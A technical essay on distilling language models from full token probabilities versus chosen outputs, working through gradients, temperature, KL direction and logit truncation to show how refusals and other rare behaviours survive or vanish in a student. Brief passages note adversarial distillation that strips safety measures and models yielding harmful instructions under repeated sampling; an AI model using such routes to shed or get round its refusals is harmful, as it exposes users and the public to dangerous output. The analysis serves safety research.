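# Distilling language models from full token probabilities or from chosen outputs, and what happens to refusals and other rare behaviours

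## Teachers, students and next-token probabilities

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model to imitate another. Usually, a developer has a large, capable model, the teacher, and wants a smaller one, the student, that behaves similarly but runs faster and costs less. With language models, the developer can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next piece of text, or only on the text the teacher writes. Most research on this choice concerns skills such as mathematics and translation. But a teacher also has rare behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests, and a student that matches its teacher on ordinary tasks may not have learned them.

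### From a prompt to a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Google DeepMind, gives a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries. When the model receives a prompt, it computes one number, a logit, for every entry. A higher logit means that the token is a likelier continuation. A function known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

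p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The example below uses invented logits for the first token of a reply to the prompt "How do I pick a lock?", with only four possible tokens to keep the arithmetic simple.

| First token of the reply | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| To | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.61 |
| You | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.22 |
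| First | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Sorry | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

The first three tokens open an answer and "Sorry" opens a refusal. Generating text requires a rule for picking one of them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the reply always begins with "To". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about three replies in a hundred begin with "Sorry". The chosen token is added to the prompt, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. One early draw can determine the whole reply, because after "Sorry" the words of an apology become very likely.

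Developers often use something between the two rules. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), when Alibaba's Qwen team tested its Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, it sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens, and among those only from the smallest group that covers 95% of the probability. In the table, the 95% rule removes "Sorry" because the other three tokens already cover 97%. The model still assigns the refusal a probability, but under this rule the refusal never appears in the output.

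### Two signals for the student

Distillation starts from a transfer set, the prompts or texts on which the student learns to imitate the teacher. In full-distribution distillation, the developer runs the teacher over these texts, takes its probabilities at each position, and adjusts the student until its own probabilities are close. Closeness is usually measured by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Output-only distillation needs only the teacher's written replies to the prompts, which the student learns to predict token by token, as it would text by a human author. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the form full-distribution distillation takes when the developer can observe only the chosen tokens, so that the target at each position is a single token with probability one instead of a full set of probabilities.

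For the lock-picking prompt, full-distribution distillation gives the student the whole last column of the table. Top-choice output, produced by greedy decoding, gives it only "To". Sampled output, produced by random draws, gives it one token per draw, so "Sorry" appears only if the developer draws enough samples.

In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used a large collection of classifiers to label new data and trained a single small neural network on the result, which they called model compression. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its present name and made the teacher's probabilities central to it. In one of their tests, a speech recognition model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5% of test frames correctly. With a teacher's probabilities as targets, the same model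 reached 57.0% on the same 3%, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on all the data. The result shows how much information probabilities can hold, but it does not compare the two forms of distillation, because the ordinary labels came with the data and were not the teacher's top choices. In 2016 Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush extended distillation to whole sequences in machine translation by training a student on sentences the teacher had produced. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a different kind of channel, because the student is trained only on the text, without the probabilities.

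Researchers often call the two forms "soft" and "hard" distillation, but "hard" has more than one meaning. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) uses it for training on the teacher's single most probable label, while *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses it for training on sampled text. A behaviour with a probability of 3% will sometimes appear in sampled text but never among the most probable labels.

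### Who can see the probabilities

Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can compute its probabilities for any text. Outsiders who use a closed model through a programming interface see only what its owner returns. Many such interfaces do not expose logits, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* points out, and people who distil from a proprietary model usually have only its text.

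This divides distillers roughly into insiders and outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, draws a similar line in its *Issue Brief* on adversarial distillation (2026). Authorised distillation takes place within a company or under a permissive licence, and may use the teacher's internal probabilities or activations. Adversarial distillation often breaches the owner's terms of use, and those who attempt it often have only the outputs. The Forum worries that they will copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures. The brief gives no measurements of how often that happens and does not discuss whether access to the probabilities would make the copy safer.

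Even developers with full access to the teacher rarely store all of its probabilities. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that a complete record needs one value per vocabulary entry at every position, and works with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. At two bytes per value, a transfer set of one billion tokens would fill about 300 terabytes, compared with a few gigabytes for the text itself. Developers can avoid the storage by running the teacher alongside the student during training, or they can save only a small selection of probabilities at each position. Much of what is called full-distribution distillation is therefore an approximation that leaves out the low-probability tokens.

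A student can also train easily on a teacher's text when the two models have different vocabularies, whereas matching probabilities token by token is simplest when they share one.

### Refusals and post-training

A refusal is a reply in which a model declines to do what the prompt asks, typically with a short apology and sometimes with a reason. Developers want models to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm. The safety policies in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, cover child sexual abuse material, instructions for dangerous activities, hate speech and harassment. The Gemma team also adds examples of refusals to its training data to stop the model from making up facts.

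Models learn to refuse mainly in post-training. In pre-training, the first and longest phase, a model learns to continue text from the web and other large collections, and it does not reliably refuse afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the common recipe for post-training in an appendix. It has two stages, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with the replies it should give. If some pairs consist of a harmful request and a polite decline, the model learns to assign a high probability to the opening words of a decline after similar requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable.

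DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. This model scores the whole reply, including the reasoning before the final answer. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), OpenAI instead trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to reason over written safety policies before it answers, a method called deliberative alignment.

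Safety training raises the probability of "Sorry" in the table above. The developer wants that probability to be close to 1 after a request for help building a bomb. But lock-picking has many innocent uses, and a model that always refused to discuss it would be a worse product. The Gemma team therefore reports both better safety than in earlier generations and a low rate of "unjustified refusals".

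### What developers report

Google DeepMind has used the teacher's probabilities to train several generations of its open models. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes smaller models that learn from the probability a large teacher gives each token in its context. The team trained all sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, in a similar way, but used only a sample of the teacher's output. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, at each position in the pre-training text the team sampled 256 logits, about 0.1% of the vocabulary, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It then set the target for every other token to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one. The sample will almost always include the tokens with high teacher probabilities, but will omit most of the very improbable ones.

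In post-training the team distilled again, this time from a large teacher that already followed instructions, and added reinforcement learning with rewards that included minimising harmful output. The report does not give the number of probabilities used at this stage. A refusal by a Gemma 3 model may therefore come from the teacher or from the student's own reinforcement learning, and it is hard to tell which from the finished model. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not mention distillation, but it describes both phases of training as similar to those of Gemma 3, so distillation is likely, though unconfirmed.

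The Qwen team used both signals, one after the other, to distil six smaller Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Its largest models instead went through four stages of post-training, two of them reinforcement learning. The smaller models first trained on text written by the teachers. Then, in a step called on-policy distillation, each student wrote its own replies, and the team adjusted the student's logits towards those of a larger Qwen3 model on that text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says distillation used a tenth of the GPU hours that the four-stage process would need. It does not specify whether the team matched the logits over the whole vocabulary or part of it, a gap that *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also notes.

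DeepSeek owned its teacher, the reasoning model R1, and could have used its probabilities, but trained the students on text instead. It fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 804,745 samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Nearly half of the samples are mathematics and about a quarter are code. For each reasoning prompt, the team sampled several replies and kept only the correct ones, so the students were trained on a filtered selection of the teacher's output. The description of the general-purpose samples in *DeepSeek-R1* lists writing, factual questions, translation and role-play, but not harmful requests.

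According to the report, the reasoning samples came from an intermediate version of the teacher, saved after the first round of reinforcement learning. The safety reward was added only in the second round. The students therefore learned reasoning from a model that had not yet had the safety training of the finished R1, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* finds no documented safety training for the students themselves. The Qwen and Llama models they started from may already have refused some harmful requests, so how the students respond to such requests has to be measured.

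A developer who compresses a model has good reasons to want the smaller model to keep its refusals. Safety training takes labelled data and computing time, and much of the appeal of distillation is that it avoids repeating post-training for every small model. Small open models also tend to run on their users' own machines, without the filters that a company can place around a model it hosts, so the only refusals there come from the student's weights. DeepSeek's researchers cite the missing filters as a reason open models do worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal.

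The transfer set may contain hardly any prompts that call for a refusal, and the teacher's text or probabilities on the other prompts may or may not reflect how it would have answered the missing ones. The question is therefore which of the teacher's behaviours the student learns from text and which it learns from probabilities, for a given transfer set.

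## What the full distribution adds to the teacher's chosen token

At each position in a text, a developer can train the student on the teacher's full distribution, on one token sampled from that distribution, or on the most probable token alone. These options use the same loss function and differ only in the target, so a little algebra shows how each one changes the student.

### The gradient for each signal

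Write p for the teacher's probabilities over the next token and q for the student's. The student computes q from its logits z with the softmax. The standard loss is the cross-entropy between a target t and q:

L = −Σ_i t_i ln q_i

In full-distribution distillation, the target is the teacher's distribution p. When the student learns from a chosen token, the target is a one-hot vector, with 1 for that token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary.

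Training follows the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when one logit changes slightly. Since ln q_i = z_i − ln Σ_k exp(z_k), raising the logit z_j changes ln q_j at a rate of 1 − q_j and every other ln q_i at a rate of −q_j. Adding up the terms gives

∂L/∂z_j = q_j Σ_i t_i − t_j = q_j − t_j

because the target sums to one. Training raises a logit whose gradient is negative and lowers one whose gradient is positive. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, derive the same gradient for the KL divergence from teacher to student, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that depends on the teacher alone.

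| Signal | Target | Gradient on the logits | Optimum for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | p | q − p | q = p |
| Sampled token | one-hot on the sampled token | q − (one-hot sample) | q = p, on average over draws |
| Top choice | one-hot on the most probable token | q − (one-hot top choice) | all probability on the top token |

The gradient from a sampled token depends on which token the teacher draws. Because the teacher draws each token with the probability that p assigns to it, the one-hot targets average to p and the gradients average to q − p. Training on sampled text therefore has the same optimum as training on full distributions, and the two differ only in noise. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) also states this equivalence, but adds that with finite data and a small student, the two kinds of training can still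 produce different students.

If the student instead trains on text made of the teacher's most likely token at each step, its loss keeps falling as it moves probability onto that token, until the token has all of it.

Suppose, for example, that the teacher assigns probabilities p = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) to three possible tokens, and that the third token begins a refusal. The student currently assigns them q = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05).

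| Signal | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Sample is token 1 (90% of draws) | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Sample is token 2 (9% of draws) | +0.80 | −0.85 | +0.05 |
| Sample is token 3 (1% of draws) | +0.80 | +0.15 | −0.95 |
| Top choice | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

Averaging the sampled rows with weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 gives exactly the full-distribution row. Once the student matches the teacher, the full-distribution gradient is zero and the sampled gradients average to zero over many draws. The top-choice gradient is (−0.10, +0.09, +0.01), so training on top-choice text keeps lowering the refusal token's probability even after the student has it right.

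Sampling noise matters most for rare tokens. In 100 draws from this teacher, the refusal token has a 37% chance of never appearing. A developer would need about 10,000 draws to estimate its probability to within a tenth of its true value, whereas the full distribution gives the probability directly. A transfer set rarely contains many replies to the same prompt, so the student has to pool what it learns from similar prompts. How well that works depends on how many similar prompts the developer has included.

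The equivalence also requires the teacher's text to be sampled from p. Many developers generate text with a cut-off, such as the 95% rule that the Qwen team used in testing. In the example, that rule removes the third token, so the student's optimum becomes (0.91, 0.09, 0). Filtering text for correctness, as DeepSeek did, has a similar effect, because the remaining text follows the distribution of correct replies rather than the teacher's own distribution.

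Top-choice text can also misrepresent the teacher's behaviour, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token, which may not belong to the most probable behaviour. Suppose a teacher opens a reply with "Sure" 40% of the time and otherwise refuses, opening with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" 20% of the time each. The teacher refuses in 60% of its sampled replies, but its greedy reply complies. When a single opening has most of the probability, greedy decoding exaggerates the teacher's usual behaviour. A teacher that refuses a borderline request seven times in ten, with the same opening each time, produces training text that always refuses it.

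The full distribution gives the teacher's probabilities for other tokens at each position, but not for what would come after those tokens. If the text in the transfer set answers the lock-picking question, the teacher's probabilities at the first position include 3% for "Sorry", and the student can learn that number. But every later position continues the answer, so the student gets no targets for what should follow "Sorry". It must have learned how to finish an apology from pre-training or from other examples. A sampled refusal provides targets for the whole reply, although the developer may have to draw many samples to get one.

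### Temperature

Developers can increase small probabilities by raising the temperature, a method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean made part of distillation in 2015. They divide all the logits by a number T before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability p_i to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. With T = 2, the example's probabilities become their square roots, (0.949, 0.300, 0.100). Rescaling gives about (0.70, 0.22, 0.07), so the refusal token's probability rises from 1% to about 7%.

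In full-distribution distillation, developers normally apply the same temperature to the teacher and the student during training, then use the student at T = 1. A student that matches the softened probabilities exactly also matches the original ones, because the differences between its logits are the same as the teacher's. The temperature therefore does not change the optimum, but it does change which errors count most before the student matches the teacher. For example, a student with q = (0.909, 0.090, 0.001) gives the third token almost no probability. The gradient on that token is −0.009 at T = 1 and about −0.025 at T = 2, nearly three times as large.

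Temperature works differently in text generation. If a developer samples the teacher's text at T = 2 and trains the student on it in the ordinary way, a student that fits the text perfectly will reproduce the softened distribution. It would open with a refusal 7% of the time instead of 1%. It would also choose other improbable tokens too often, which is one reason developers tend to generate training text at moderate temperatures.

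Large vocabularies limit how much a higher temperature can help. *TAID* (Shing, Misaki and colleagues, 2025), a distillation study from the Japanese company Sakana AI, reports that a language model's lowest-ranked tokens typically have probabilities between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹¹. A hundred thousand tokens at 10⁻¹⁰ together hold a hundred-thousandth of the probability. At T = 2, each rises to 10⁻⁵ before rescaling, so together they weigh as much as a token to which the teacher gave a probability of 1. Much of the student's training would then go into copying the order of tokens that neither model will ever produce.

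### Forward and reverse KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetrical, and the choice of direction affects rare outputs a great deal. Forward KL averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities over the teacher's distribution, and reverse KL averages it over the student's:

Forward KL = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Reverse KL = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

Both sums are zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The gradient of forward KL is q − p. The table below shows both sums for the student that gives the refusal token almost no probability.

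| Token | Teacher p | Student q | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.909 | −0.009 | +0.009 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (refusal) | 0.01 | 0.001 | +0.023 | −0.002 |
| Sum | | | 0.014 | 0.007 |

The student gives the refusal a tenth of the probability it should have. In forward KL, the refusal term adds 0.023 to the loss, and the whole penalty comes from this term. In reverse KL, the refusal term is slightly negative, and the penalty comes only from the small excess on token 1. If the student drops the refusal, forward KL becomes infinite, but reverse KL rises only to about 0.010. This is because dropping an output of probability ε adds at most about −ln(1 − ε) to reverse KL when the student redistributes that probability proportionally among the other outputs.

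The gradients differ even more. For reverse KL, the gradient on the logit of token j is q_j [ln(q_j / p_j) − R], where R is the reverse KL itself. Because of the factor q_j, a token with almost no probability in the student receives almost no correction. When the student's probability for the refusal has fallen to one in a million, the forward KL gradient is still −0.01, but the reverse KL gradient is about a thousand times smaller. A student trained with reverse KL is therefore unlikely to recover a rare output once it has lost it.

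Reverse KL penalises a student more heavily than forward KL for doing something the teacher almost never does. Suppose the teacher refuses a dangerous request 99.99% of the time and the student complies 5% of the time. Treating the reply as a choice between refusing and complying, forward KL is about 0.05 and reverse KL about 0.26. Reverse KL is therefore a good way to suppress behaviour that the teacher almost never shows, though it is a poor way to teach an occasional refusal. This matters for on-policy distillation, which often uses reverse KL.

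Researchers usually discuss the choice between forward and reverse KL in terms of the student's limited size, since a small student cannot reproduce every detail of a large teacher's distribution. Forward KL pushes the student to cover the whole distribution, so it may spread its probability too thinly, which researchers call mode averaging. With reverse KL, the student may concentrate on the teacher's most common outputs and drop the rest, which they call mode collapse.

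Shing and colleagues measured the effect on real models. They trained the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to imitate the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini on about 200,000 conversations. They then ranked the vocabulary by the teacher's probabilities and added up the student's probabilities at the two ends of the ranking. Their method, TAID, trains the student towards a blend of its own logits and the teacher's, and shifts the blend towards the teacher as training goes on.

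| Training objective | Head: top 10 tokens | Tail: lowest-ranked 20% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.216 | 40.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Reverse KL | 0.227 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| TAID | 0.218 | 39.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Reverse KL left the tail with a fifth of the probability it had under forward KL, as expected from the formulas. But even under forward KL, the tail's total probability is only about four in a million. A refusal with a probability of 1% would rank far above the tail, so the experiment confirms the direction of the effect but does not measure its size for such behaviours. The table also omits the teacher's probability masses, so it does not show which student was closest to the teacher.

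Results on ordinary tasks do not settle which direction of KL is better. On a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, TinyLlama reached 3.48 with reverse KL and 2.71 with forward KL when Phi-3-mini was the teacher. Forward KL did slightly better with the other two pairs of models. When Anshumann and colleagues pre-trained students with 300 million parameters, the loss on held-out text was much lower with forward KL (2.75) than with reverse KL (3.37). A student trained on the text without a teacher reached 2.81. However, this measure favours forward KL because both heavily penalise a model for giving a low probability to a word that does occur.

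### Storing only part of the distribution

The obvious way to save storage is to keep only the k largest probabilities at each position. At a single position, no other set of k tokens gives a smaller total error after rescaling. Over a whole training run, however, this method has a serious flaw because it consistently leaves out the less likely tokens.

In the example, saving the top two probabilities gives a target of (0.90, 0.09, 0). These sum to 0.99, so the general formula for the gradient becomes 0.99 q_j − t_j. For the third token this is 0.99 q_3, which is positive whatever the student's probability is, so training always lowers the probability of the refusal. The gradients vanish at q = (0.909, 0.091, 0). Even if the developer never rescales the saved probabilities, the student ends up slightly overconfident in the saved tokens and gives the omitted one no probability.

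Anshumann and colleagues measured the damage using 300-million-parameter students and a 3-billion-parameter teacher. They report both the loss and the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| What the student receives at each position | Loss on text | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 probabilities | 3.04 | 10.6% |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
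| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Random sample, about 12 different tokens | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Students trained on 25 or fewer of the teacher's probabilities did worse than the student trained on plain web text, which scored 2.81. The teacher was almost perfectly calibrated, so the students' overconfidence came from truncating its probabilities.

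One repair, spreading the missing probability evenly over the vocabulary, fixed the calibration but raised the loss to 2.85, because real tails are very uneven. Another adds a "ghost token" that stands for everything outside the top k, so the student learns how much probability the tail should have in total. With 50 saved tokens, this lowered the loss to 2.77. But the ghost token does not identify the tokens in the tail. If the refusal token were among them, the student would learn to give the tail 1% of the probability without learning that this 1% belongs to a refusal.

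Their solution is to draw 50 tokens from the teacher's distribution at each position, with repeats, and use each token's count divided by 50 as its target probability. The 50 draws contain about 12 different tokens on average. A token with a probability of 1% appears in about 40% of such samples, and one with a probability of 0.01% appears in about 0.5%. When the rarer token does appear, its target is at least 0.02, far above its true probability. On average, this excess exactly offsets the positions where the token is absent, so both the target and the gradient are correct on average. On one batch of data, the gradient from random samples was within 4 degrees of the full-distribution gradient. The angle was 58 degrees when only the teacher's top 12 tokens were used, and still 30 degrees with the top 300.

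With this method, a single draw per position gives a one-hot target, as in output-only distillation, and more draws bring the target closer to p. Further draws soon add little. The student's loss was 2.77 with an average of 2.4 different tokens per position and 2.75 with an average of 5. The comparison with output-only distillation is imperfect because these students were trained on web text, while in output-only distillation each sampled token also becomes part of the context for later tokens.

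The details of a sampling scheme can determine how much weight rare tokens get. The Gemma 3 Technical Report also describes sampling, with 256 draws per position, but the targets were the teacher's rescaled probabilities for the drawn tokens. Taken literally, this differs from using counts because it underweights rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01% would appear in about 2.5% of the sets of 256 draws, and its target would be only about 0.01% when it did, so on average it would get a fortieth of its proper weight. A token at 1% would appear in more than nine sets out of ten and would lose little weight.

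Simple truncation to the top 50 tokens will normally keep a refusal that has a probability of 1% or more, because at most 100 tokens can be that likely at the same position and usually only a handful are. It mainly removes behaviours with much lower probabilities.

Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal what the student has lost. In a larger experiment, Anshumann and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher. The student trained on the teacher's top 12 probabilities had a much worse loss than the one trained on plain text (2.50 against 2.37), yet it scored higher on a set of standard language tests (56.6 against 55.6). Many such tests depend on which answer a model ranks first, and a student can rank answers well even if its probabilities for unlikely ones are far too low.

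### Whether more information makes a better student

The teacher's full distribution, p, contains everything the other signals contain, since one can find the top choice or draw a sample from p but cannot recover p from either. Ghita and colleagues therefore call the teacher's probabilities a "richer signal" than its discrete outputs. This extra information does not guarantee that a small student, trained for a limited time, will perform better when it tries to match the whole distribution.

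Wang and colleagues tested this directly. In each experiment, a teacher wrote replies to a set of prompts, and several students trained on the same replies. One learned from the tokens in the text (hard labels), another from the teacher's full distribution at each position (soft labels), and others from a weighted mixture of the two losses. These transfer sets held about 66,000 examples for general reasoning, 50,000 for mathematics and 157,000 for code. The scores below are averages over several benchmarks, and all soft-label training uses forward KL.

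| Teacher and student | Hard labels | Soft labels | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 0.5B | 24.8 | 31.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 1.5B | 42.8 | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B to 3B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B to 1B | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 1B | 11.2 | 14.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B to 1.5B | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B to 1.5B | 54.2 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
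| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 |

Soft labels beat hard labels in seven of the nine pairs, sometimes by a wide margin, and the mixture beat both in all nine. The mixture's figures somewhat overstate its advantage, since several come from the more elaborate mixing rules the researchers tried. But a simple fixed mixture also beat both pure methods in the three pairs for which they compared all the rules, scoring 53.6 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, 24.2 with the Llama student and 55.0 with the Qwen2.5-Math student. Training was slower with soft labels, taking 14.1 seconds per step compared with 8.3 seconds for hard labels on the same hardware.

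Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on a mismatch between training and use. The student is trained to predict the next token of text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, where one bad token can lead to contexts absent from its training. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality exposure bias. Adding hard labels made the student's probabilities fit the teacher's less well on the teacher's text, but the reduction in exposure bias more than compensated.

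The study divides positions in a text into "bridges" and "gardens". At a bridge, the next token has to be right. For example, writing a minus sign instead of a plus in a calculation makes the rest of the working wrong. In a garden, several tokens will do, as when a review could call a film either "excellent" or "great". The formal definition is based on how much the student's error would grow over the continuation if one token were forced at a position and the teacher wrote the rest. If the total over all possible tokens exceeds a threshold, the position is a bridge. Soft labels preserve variety in gardens, but an imperfectly trained student may leave too much probability on wrong tokens at bridges. Hard labels concentrate the probability on the token in the text.

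This measure takes too much computation for a real language model, so the researchers built three artificial languages of 64 tokens each, for dialogue, mathematics and code, with a scripted teacher. In all three, hard labels gave less error at bridges and soft labels gave less error in gardens. For dialogue, the overall exposure bias was 0.064 with hard labels, 0.175 with soft labels and 0.047 with the mixture. The paper also proves that a mixture can be best, but the proof assumes much of what one would want it to show, namely that the teacher is nearly certain at bridges and that soft-label students are underconfident there.

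These results are puzzling. If the hard labels are fair samples, a mixture of hard and soft losses has the same average gradient, q − p, as either loss alone. The mixture should therefore have the same optimum, and the extra noise should not help. The likely explanation is that this argument assumes an endless supply of fresh samples, which the students never come close to having. A stored transfer set has one sampled token at each position, so a student that goes through the set twice sees the same token both times. Wang and colleagues observed that hard-label students became more confident than soft-label ones, which fits this explanation.

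If so, part of the benefit may come simply from greater confidence. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, entropy regularisation, which adjusts the spread of the probabilities in the same way at every position, raised the soft-label score from 51.9 to 54.5, most of the way to the mixture's 55.2. Changing the temperature during training gave 53.8 or 54.2, depending on the direction. But the position also seems to matter. A rule that gives hard labels more weight where the teacher is confident scored 53.8. Reversing the rule lowered the score to 51.8, about the same as for soft labels alone, and using random tokens as hard labels lowered it to 49.0.

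These findings show that the full distribution does not always make the more capable student. But the benchmarks measure correct answers, and the gains at bridges come from removing probability from unlikely alternatives. In the artificial languages, the teacher gives its main choice at a critical position a probability of 94% to 98% and divides the rest among three others, which hard labels suppress. If an unlikely alternative were a refusal that the developer wanted to keep, the same training could suppress it too. The study did not test refusals, so a higher benchmark score for hard labels or mixtures is no evidence that they preserve refusals.

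Ghita and colleagues also found that no method was best on every measure when they compressed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to classify financial headlines into 35 types of event. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities over a written explanation and a label chose the right class most often, but students trained on labels alone gave better probabilities for the classes. However, training updated only small add-on matrices (LoRA) in the label-trained students and the model's main blocks in the others, so the two groups differed in more than the training signal. When students matched the teacher's probabilities only at the label, without the explanation, results were unstable, and general knowledge declined as training data increased.

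### When the teacher is almost certain

The differences between the signals shrink as the teacher becomes more confident. If p = (0.999, 0.001), the full-distribution gradient and the top-choice gradient differ by 0.001 on each logit, and a sampled token is the top choice 99.9% of the time.

An early experiment with text classifiers shows this. In *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data*, Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah (2019) used Google's language model BERT to train much smaller networks to sort reviews and articles into 2 to 14 classes. Some students learned from the teacher's most probable class and others from its logits.

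| Dataset | Top choice | Logits and internal representations |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 93.17% | 94.33% |
| Electronics reviews (Elec) | 92.57% | 93.56% |
| Wikipedia topics (DBPedia) | 98.97% | 99.06% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 91.21% | 91.70% |

The gap was about one percentage point or less, and even that may overstate the value of the probabilities, because the second group of students also learned to imitate the teacher's internal representations. To explain the narrow gap, the researchers measured how unevenly the teacher spread its probability over the classes. On film reviews the variance was 0.249, where 0.250 would mean complete certainty every time. With two classes, that corresponds to a typical confidence of about 99.9%, so the logits added little information beyond the teacher's chosen class.

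Language models that write text tend to be less certain than image classifiers. Shing and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, spread its predictions much more widely than the image classifier they compared it with. But certainty varies from one position to the next. A model with strong safety training may be almost certain to refuse a request for help with building a bomb, while its probability for the first word is split fairly evenly between "I" and "Sorry". At such a prompt, the student can learn from the text alone that the teacher refuses, and the full distribution mainly adds information about how the refusal is worded.

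The full distribution also includes the small chance that the teacher complies. A teacher that refuses a type of request 99.9% of the time will comply with about a thousand of every million such requests. A student that matched the teacher's full distribution perfectly would comply just as often. If the teacher's greedy reply is a refusal, training on that reply alone would instead push the student towards refusing every time.

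## Two ways to be rare, and what counts as preservation

A teacher may comply with a bomb-making request once in a thousand tries, and may refuse only one in ten thousand of all the prompts it receives. The compliance is rare because the teacher seldom produces it even when the prompt comes up, whereas the refusal is rare because few people send a prompt that calls for one. When a prompt does call for refusal, the teacher almost always refuses. This difference largely determines which training signal can pass the behaviour on to a student.

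### Rare by prompt and rare by output

For any prompt, some share of the teacher's sampled replies would show a given behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this share the prompt's elicitation probability. A behaviour is rare by prompt if this probability is close to 1 on a few prompts and close to 0 on the rest. It is rare by output if the probability is low on common prompts.

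The two can have the same overall rate, which is the average elicitation probability over all prompts. The table compares two invented behaviours that each occur once in 10,000 replies.

| | Rare by prompt | Rare by output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that can produce the behaviour | 1 in 10,000 | All |
| Elicitation probability on those prompts | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one case in 10,000 sampled replies | 63% | 63% |
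| Prompts with an elicitation probability above one half | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Average number of cases in 10,000 greedy replies | 1 | 0 |

Jones and colleagues call the third row aggregate risk and the fourth behaviour frequency. A developer who only counts incidents in a log of replies sees the aggregate risk and cannot tell the two behaviours apart. To distinguish them, the developer can resend the offending prompt a hundred times. The behaviour that is rare by prompt will appear nearly every time, and the other almost never.

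Many behaviours fall between the two. Jones and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models, when sampled often enough, sometimes gave useful instructions in response to prompts they nearly always refused. Refusal can be rare in either way. If a teacher refuses 3% of the time when asked about picking locks, that refusal is rare by output, while its refusal to help build a bomb is rare by prompt.

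Rarity also depends on which prompts you count. Refusals are very rare among answers to mathematics questions but make up most of the correct answers on a safety benchmark. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) stress that inputs which are very rare in training can become much more likely in use, especially when an adversary chooses them. For example, a refusal may be the right response to one training prompt in ten thousand but to half of an attacker's prompts.

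### What each signal should carry

The three cases below differ in the kind of rarity and in how much the rare prompts resemble ordinary ones. The entries are deductions from what each signal contains, not experimental results.

| Teacher's behaviour | Rare by | Top-choice text | Sampled text | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a weapons request | Prompt | Carries it if such requests are in the transfer set | Same | Same, with other wordings and the small chance of complying |
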